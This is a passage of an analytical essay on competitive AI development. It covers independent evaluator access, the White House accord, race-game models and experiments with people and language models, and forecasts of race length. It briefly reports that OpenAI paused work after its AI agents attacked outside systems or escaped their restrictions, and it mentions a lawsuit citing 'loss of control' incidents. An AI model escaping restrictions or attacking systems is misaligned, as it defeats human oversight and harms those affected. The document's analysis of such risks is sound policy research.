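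Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said that it removes confidential information.

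In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, all with limited assignments. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

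Safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

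Apollo's terms for publication are stronger. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

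Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make breaches harder to find.

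The evaluators' published terms let outsiders compare what OpenAI promised with what it delivered. But no agreement entitled a rival or a regulator to penalise OpenAI for any shortfall, so the visible consequence has been public criticism.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

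Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. These promises cover how a company supervises itself and do not address how fast it develops AI.

The accord leaves verification partly to the companies. It names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply with checks of very different quality. The accord is also not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

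An accord with weak terms can let a company replace a harder promise with an easier one. OpenAI said that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the assessments satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

In Han and colleagues' model, a signatory that breaks its commitment is slowed down and often loses the prize. The accord has no such penalty, though it improves on separate pledges by asking roughly the same thing of all its signatories. It could help companies that would be careful without a penalty if they knew their rivals were careful too, but it gives little protection against a company that gains by cheating.

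### Pauses without an agreement

OpenAI slowed its work twice after its AI agents attacked outside systems or escaped their restrictions. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September, it suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models could use software tools, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

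These pauses applied only to OpenAI, which decided when they would end. Its embedded evaluators had not yet started work, so the public had to rely largely on the company's account. OpenAI had made no promises to its rivals that resuming early would have broken.

The pauses still count against the simplest reading of the race model, in which a developer in the prisoner's dilemma never holds back on its own. The incidents may have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk to itself. If a setback is likely enough, caution is worthwhile without any agreement, at least if rivals are cautious too. Or OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit can make unsafe work more expensive even for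 a developer that never promised to be safe.

Anthropic announced limits on its own AI development on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but accepts limits on its speed. After training a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

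Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day waiting period is too short to achieve much. If AI needed six more generations of models to improve itself to a critical level, six waiting periods would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei himself calls the waiting period a first small step.

Like the earlier pledges, the waiting period applies only to Anthropic and has no stated penalty. An evaluator with access to the company's computer records could probably check it more easily than a general promise to be careful, because it bans a particular use of a particular model for a fixed time. The evaluator would find it harder to decide whether a piece of research was aimed at improving future models.

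Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who join it because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If safer companies attract better researchers, they may also move faster, which would reduce the speed advantage of unsafe work. The added speed would help even in a short race, where a small gain in sales would not. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting, and it concerns practices that outsiders can see, whereas a company that cheated in secret would keep its reputation.

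### Who could enforce an agreement

Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use ordinary legal contracts to enforce their agreements. This may be difficult for AI companies because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally challenging and will need government support. He also proposes limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.

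His November essay goes further and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law could provide the sanction that the 2026 pledges lack. But the companies it covered would lose the freedom to refuse, which protects useful risk-taking in Han and colleagues' model, and the regulator would again have to judge whether the risk was high enough to justify the rule.

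The same problem is harder to solve in agreements between countries. Amodei warns that any agreement with an authoritarian government must account for possible secret violations, and no higher institution could reliably slow down a government that cheated.

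## What people and language models do in the race game

In the race models, developers copy whoever earns most or work out their best reply, but real people may do neither. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play the race game, and Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models. Neither study varied the length of the race, so the evidence on length comes from other experiments and a study of competing scientists.

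### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Each played the part of a company and raced against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose whether to act safely or unsafely, then saw what the other had done and how far each had advanced.

The payoffs in each round were those of the main model without detection, from 0.6 to 2.4. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got half each. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. If they had been unsafe in every round, the probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%,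 depending on the version of the game. It was proportionally lower if they had been unsafe less often.

Both players raced for the same number of rounds, whereas unsafe developers in Han and colleagues' model finish sooner. When both players were unsafe, they therefore avoided the cost of safety but did not finish any faster. The next table gives average earnings over the whole race for players who never change their behaviour.

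| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones when the maximum risk is above 13%. The same payoffs imply that unconditional safety is risk-dominant above 66%, so the versions with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90% fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, respectively. If people behaved like the imitators in the model, almost all would be unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost all would be safe at 90%.

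The actual differences were much smaller. After the first round, players were unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

### Little response to the size of the risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how often they acted unsafely. To measure that attitude, they asked participants to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. But people behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

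The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. People were unsafe more often in this version, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the comparison is weak because it ran after the other two and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The test also treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they responded to each other. In regressions that control for nationality and allow for this dependence, the differences between the risk levels are no longer statistically significant.

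### Responding to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are exploratory.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficients for the rival's last move are 0.61 and 0.64. For players who had just been safe themselves, this means the odds of being unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move was unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of being unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

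The size of this reaction is uncertain. Some pairs may be more unsafe than others throughout the race, in which case a rival's unsafe move is partly a sign of the sort of pair the player is in. The registered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of statistical significance. With that coefficient, the same player's chance of being unsafe would rise from 50% to 57%.

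The paper's title claims that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is even weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead reduced the log-odds of an unsafe move by 0.30 in one regression and 0.24 in another. Only the first estimate is statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. When the regression does not separate these situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play.

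Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their regressions do not show what causes what. One reason is that players get ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many people who tend to be unsafe anyway. An experimenter could test whether falling behind makes people take risks by giving a head start to one randomly chosen player in each pair.

### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model with the main model's three strategies and a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. They added the fourth strategy because many participants opened with an unsafe move and later responded to their rival's moves.

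When players respond strongly to differences in payoff, unconditional unsafe play dominates at low risk. The new strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the other player, replaces it at a maximum risk of about 20%, and conditional safety becomes dominant at about 60%. The change at 20% has little effect on behaviour, because two players using the new strategy remain unsafe throughout the race. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model, players are unsafe 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

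Conditional safety does well at 90% partly because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a conditionally safe player finishes half a step behind and so cannot suffer one. That player earns an average of 16.6, while a player who was also unsafe from the start would earn 6.8. Conditional safety depends on a similar exemption in Han and colleagues' long races.

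The model fits the experiment only if its players barely respond to payoffs. At the best-fitting intensity of selection, 0.01, a player copies someone who earns 10 units more only 52.5% of the time. Players also pick a strategy at random in 5% of updates. If people chose among the four strategies at random, they would be unsafe exactly half the time at every level of risk, which is close to the observed 56% to 64%, so the fit is only weak evidence that people use these strategies.

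### A single race length

The race lasts nine rounds on average, so the prize of 100 is worth about 11 per round, compared with a market of 4. The two would be equal at 25 rounds, which makes this a short race, though a less extreme one than the 100-round example, where the prize per round is 25 times the market.

Some races lasted longer than others by chance, but this does not help to test the effect of length. From the fifth round on, players expected the same number of further rounds whether they were in the sixth round or the fifteenth. The experiment also had no version without a competitor, which would have shown how often people take these risks when they are not racing.

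### The same race between language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player race. The next table shows how often each of five of these models was unsafe at each maximum risk, based on ten races per model and risk level. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
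|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Over the first five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafely 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Opus 5 almost always played unsafely at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. If it played equally often at each level, its 33% average implies that it mostly played safely at 60% too. These choices earn a pair of players the most at each level of risk. Two copies of one model may reach that outcome more easily than two strangers, because each copy tends to do what the other does.

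GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices had little connection with its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Pham and colleagues also grouped players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into two.

### Can a language model follow the race?

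A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven models. It could recall the rules but had trouble applying them as the race went on.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff of one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
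| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The seven models may have understood the race much better, but the audit did not cover them. The small model's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they gave it a card with the consequences of each move, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. When they framed the same game with different stories, the share ranged from 0% to about 33%.

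They then replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story affected the model's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the rules were the same. The model also failed a comprehension test on this version of the game.

Instructions about character had an even larger effect on the main models. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way, including five of the seven main ones. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to their unsafe play.

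Pham and colleagues warn against treating a model's choices in this game as evidence of its general safety or its attitude to risk. A model that often chooses the safe option may be responding to the wording of the prompt, and it could behave very differently when doing real work.

### Repeated games of different lengths

In experiments that Pedro Dal Bó reported in 2005, people played a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game continued after each round with a probability of zero, one half or three quarters, for an average of one, two or four rounds. People cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. They also cooperated more in games with an uncertain end than in games with a known length of two or four rounds.

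In 2011, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied how people's play changes as they gain experience. In their game, two defectors earned 25 each, while a lone defector earned 50 and left the other player with 12. Two cooperators earned 32, 40 or 48 each, and the game continued after each round with a probability of one half or three quarters. The thresholds below follow from these payoffs and compare always defecting with cooperating until the other player defects.

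| Payoff when both cooperate | Cooperation can be an equilibrium above | Cooperation is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With experience, people came to cooperate at high rates only where cooperation was risk-dominant, though not in every such case. This gives some support to Han and colleagues' use of risk dominance to predict behaviour. It also fits their claim that conditional strategies work better when players expect to play together for longer.

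But these games have no prize at the end, so we cannot learn from them whether a large prize makes retaliation useless, as it does in the short-race model. In the race, mutual safety is worthwhile only because of the risk of a setback, so a longer race does not automatically give players more to gain from it.

### Races for a patent

In patent-race experiments, players compete for a prize, but they usually gain speed by spending money instead of cutting safety. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the theory of Harris and Vickers, in which effort depends on the gap between rivals and the distance to the finish. Tied players invested more when they were closer to the end, as the theory predicts, but so did players in general, so being tied may have had little to do with it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and competition did not fade as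 the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the results gave the theory only limited support.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied both the players' starting positions and their distance from the target. On average, tied players made the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. Followers in this experiment partly gave up, whereas followers in the safety race seem, if anything, to take more risks. The two-step example of a race produces the same contrast, depending on whether going faster costs money or reduces safety.

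### Racing and quality in structural biology

Scientists race to publish first, but careful experiments take time. Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects structural biology in *Race to the Bottom*. Researchers in this field determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, along with objective measures of quality such as how finely the data resolve the structure.

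Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures. As a measure of each project's potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only what researchers could have known beforehand. Their main comparison, which covers 16,215 of the structures, is between projects near the top of the range of potential and projects near the bottom.

The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be part of a race between teams, from a base of about 6%. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner than the usual 1.8 years, and the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

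Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to study. Among projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. This makes the link between haste and low quality less certain.

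Hill and Stein therefore also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map many different proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a project's potential rose. In a separate survey experiment, they randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is more direct evidence that competition itself leads people to cut corners, though it concerns what scientists said they would do.

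Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A poor protein structure can be replaced, so these losses are much easier to repair than the disasters in the race models.

The study compares prizes of different sizes, which is related to comparing races of different lengths but not the same. If projects take about as long whatever their potential, those with more potential offer a larger prize per year. Scientists do rush these projects more, but Hill and Stein attribute this to the number of competitors they attract. Competitors in a long race might therefore be just as careless if there were as many of them.

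### An experiment on race length

To test whether length matters as Han and colleagues claim, researchers would need to vary the number of rounds and the prize separately. They could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's game by setting the maximum risk at 40% and giving the race a constant chance of ending after each round, either one in nine or one in ninety. Four versions of the game would be enough. The predictions in the table come from applying the main model's three strategies to this game's payoffs.

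| Average number of rounds | Prize | Prize per round | What imitation selects | Better for both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 11.1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90 | 1,000 | 11.1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 | Conditionally safe | Unsafe |
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | Conditionally safe | Unsafe |

If the model is right, people will behave alike in races with the same prize per round, even if one race is ten times as long as the other. If they respond to length itself, they will behave alike in the two nine-round races. The races with a small prize per round would also test the reversed dilemma, in which the model predicts that players will choose safety although both would earn more by being unsafe.

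The researchers should assign people to all four versions at random over the same period, and convert points into money at different rates so that total pay is similar across versions. They should also analyse opening moves separately, because in the races with a small prize per round, a player who starts unsafe and then copies the rival would do slightly better than a conditionally safe player. This could make the predicted contrast harder to detect.

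A further set of races could expose losers to the same risk of a setback as winners. Conditionally safe players would then no longer be protected when they retaliate, and the model would predict unsafe play in all four versions. If people still played safe when the prize per round was small, the case for safety in long races would not depend on losers avoiding the setback.

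## How to tell whether a race is short or long

Members of Han and colleagues' group write in The Conversation that regulators need to establish how long each race is likely to last. Because the model compares the prize per round with market income, a regulator would need to estimate how many years away the decisive lead is, and also what that lead is worth to the developer that gets it and what the competing developers' combined annual income is now.

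ratio = value of the lead / (years to the lead × yearly income)

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is worth $10 trillion and developers earn $70 billion a year. If the lead is three years away, it is worth $3.3 trillion for each year of the race, about 48 times current annual income. At 25 years, that falls to $400 billion, about 6 times current income.

In the model, no single ratio separates short races from long ones, but we can calculate the thresholds for any ratio. The next table assumes the usual values and no detection.

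| Ratio | All safe earns more than all unsafe above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In the first two rows, where the lead is three and 25 years away, developers neglect safety to their own detriment over nearly the same range of risks. The reversed dilemma, in which more risk-taking would be better in the model, begins only when the ratio falls below about 0.28. With these illustrative figures, that would require the lead to be about 520 years away. If retaliating developers bear the normal risk of unsafe work, low ratios produce a reversed dilemma only if there is some detection.

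### A race that is already over

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine is easier to classify than a race still under way. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer reported combined vaccine revenue of about $75 billion for 2021 and 2022, and Moderna reported about $36 billion.

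No company could sell a Covid vaccine in the United States before authorisation, so income from that market was zero during the race and the ratio was infinite. Pfizer earned about $42 billion in 2020 from its whole business, but those sales don't belong in the ratio because they did not depend on how fast it developed a vaccine. A harmful vaccine could have damaged sales of Pfizer's other products, which gave the company a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

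In the model, developers in such a short race skip precautions unless the risk is very high. Yet Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on about 44,000 people, and Moderna tested its own on about 30,000. The FDA had said in June 2020 that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and in October it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer's chief executive had said the company might know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, but Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data.

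In the model, an unsafe developer reaches the prize first. In the Covid-19 vaccine race, a company that skipped the large trial could not have won the prize in the United States. But Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had shown that it worked. Both races were equally short, and the outcomes differed because the two governments had different requirements for approval.

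Companies also went faster without dropping the trials by building up production while the trials were still running, and governments took on much of the financial risk. The United States, for example, agreed in July 2020 to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if the FDA authorised it. If the vaccine had failed, the companies and governments would have lost money, but nobody would have received an untested product.

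The case also shows that the prize is hard to estimate in advance. In early 2020, nobody knew how many doses the world would buy or for how many years. Coming first mattered less than it does in the model, since Moderna finished a week after Pfizer and still earned tens of billions of dollars. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021 and earned nothing from them.

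### What AI developers earn, and what a lead might be worth

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At this rate, their combined annual revenue would be about $108 billion. Including Google and other rivals would raise the total.

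Anthropic's revenue figure is more reliable than OpenAI's, because Anthropic published it in its IPO prospectus, while OpenAI's comes from one unnamed person. The companies also count revenue differently. Mixing the two methods led investors to put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion when it was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Some of Anthropic's revenue is also doubtful. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

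None of this affects the test much, because another $20 billion a year would lower the ratio by only about a sixth. The choice between revenue and profit matters more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so if we counted profit, current income would be close to zero and the race would look even shorter.

The value of the lead is far less certain. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026). A winner that captured 5% of that each year for five years would earn $10 trillion, but nobody knows whether one company could keep that much.

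Share prices offer a rough check on the size of the prize. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If shareholders thought the lead was worth $10 trillion, expected to receive all of it and ignored the delay, that price implies they gave Anthropic less than about an 18% chance of winning it. Part of the price must also reflect ordinary future profits. It therefore seems sensible to try a much smaller prize too.

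### How far away the lead is

Forecasts of advanced AI disagree by decades, partly because they concern different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

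*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is at the slow end. The institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. The median date for the superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

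Two forecasts from February 2026 fall in between. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts that more than 99% of AI research and development will be automated in late 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, under a definition that also requires robotic abilities.

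The next table applies the test to these dates, counting from the end of 2026 and using a yearly income of $108 billion.

| Forecast | Years away | Ratio if the lead is worth $10 trillion | Ratio if it is worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | 1 | 93 | 9.3 |
| METR, AI research automated | 6 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Metaculus, general intelligence | 7 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, general intelligence | 24 | 3.9 | 0.39 |

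These years are shorter than the model's race length, which is the time a developer taking full precautions would need. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. With the usual speed advantage of 1.5 from skipping precautions, one year would become a year and a half, and the first ratio would fall from 93 to 62.

Both the fastest and the slowest forecasts are hard to accept as they stand. Lifland and colleagues changed their views mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Less than three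 months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from the report below 4%. They published their new analysis quickly and warn that it may contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should shorten but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

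The expert panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and already seemed to be underestimating progress. Its median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. But software tasks are only a small part of what the panel's definition of general intelligence requires, so an automated AI researcher could arrive soon even if general intelligence arrives slowly.

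### What survives the disagreement

Under all of these forecasts, the ratio is above 0.28 at today's revenue, even if the lead is worth only $1 trillion. The model therefore gives no reason currently to push AI developers to take more risk than they would choose. In a short race, whether a regulator should restrain them still depends on the setback probability, which none of these forecasts estimates.

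The result for the slow forecast may not last, because the model assumes constant market income while real revenue is growing quickly. With a $10 trillion lead 24 years away, the ratio falls below 0.28 if income averages more than about $1.5 trillion a year until then. Income would reach that average if it grew from $108 billion by a little over 18% a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter.

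Under the fast forecast, the ratio could not plausibly fall to 0.28. If a $10 trillion lead is one year away, developers' yearly income would have to be about $36 trillion, almost a third of the world's economic output, to bring the ratio that low. If the lead is six years away, their income would have to be about $6 trillion a year.

Revenue growth can also be a sign that the lead is getting closer. The AI Futures Project uses the leading AI company's revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. In that case, higher revenue lowers the ratio by raising current income but raises it by shortening the estimated time left, so a regulator should update both figures together.

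The estimates can change a great deal from one check to the next. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model. The median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020, though it moved later by two years in the year to February 2026. A law that treated a race as long for the next decade would rely on an estimate that might change within a year.

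### The length developers believe in

In the model, developers copy whoever earns more, so their beliefs about the length of the race don't affect their choices. Real companies have to choose their precautions before anyone has won, so they act on the length they expect.

A mistaken belief about a race's length can be expensive. In a race of 100,000 rounds with a setback probability of 0.6 and no detection, safe developers earn 1.05 each per round and unsafe ones 0.83, and imitation leads developers to safety even if retaliation carries the usual risk. If they all believe that the race will last 100 rounds, they will neglect safety and lose about a fifth of their income, even though the technology and the prize are the same.

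In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Politicians and companies who think the winner will take everything feel pressure to hurry and cut corners, and are less willing to talk to their rivals. Such language makes the prize seem larger and the finish nearer, and both raise developers' estimate of the ratio used in the test.

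A developer and a panel of experts can disagree widely about how long a race will last. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A company that believed this was planning for a race of about two years, while the median expert on the panel would later expect more than two decades. The two definitions differ, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

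A forecast can affect the race. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development if their dates are right, but a rival could take the same dates as a reason to hurry. Publishing a forecast of a short race could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether companies and governments believe others will slow down too.

### What makes a race longer

Accidents can lengthen a race. AstraZeneca stopped its vaccine trials in September 2020 after a participant in Britain fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one did not restart until late October, and the company never obtained authorisation in the United States. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026 after deciding it did not meet safety standards.

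In the main model of Han and colleagues, a disaster ruins the developer that took the risk but does not delay its rivals, drive away their customers or lead to new rules. If one company's accident delayed everyone, careless work would lengthen the race and lower the value of the prize per round. Rivals would then have a reason to monitor one another's precautions. But each company would bear only part of the harm from the delay it caused, so it might still take too much risk.

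Regulators and developers can also lengthen a race deliberately. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). In November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release new systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. METR found that month that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the call for a slower pace had not slowed the company's development by then.

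A two-year delay does not turn a short race into a long one. Moving a $10 trillion lead from one year away to three lowers the ratio from 93 to 31, which barely changes the model's thresholds. A regulator would have to delay the lead by more than 300 years to lower the ratio to 0.28. The benefit of an extra two years must come from what people learn in that time, which the main model leaves out.

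### Whether there is a finish line

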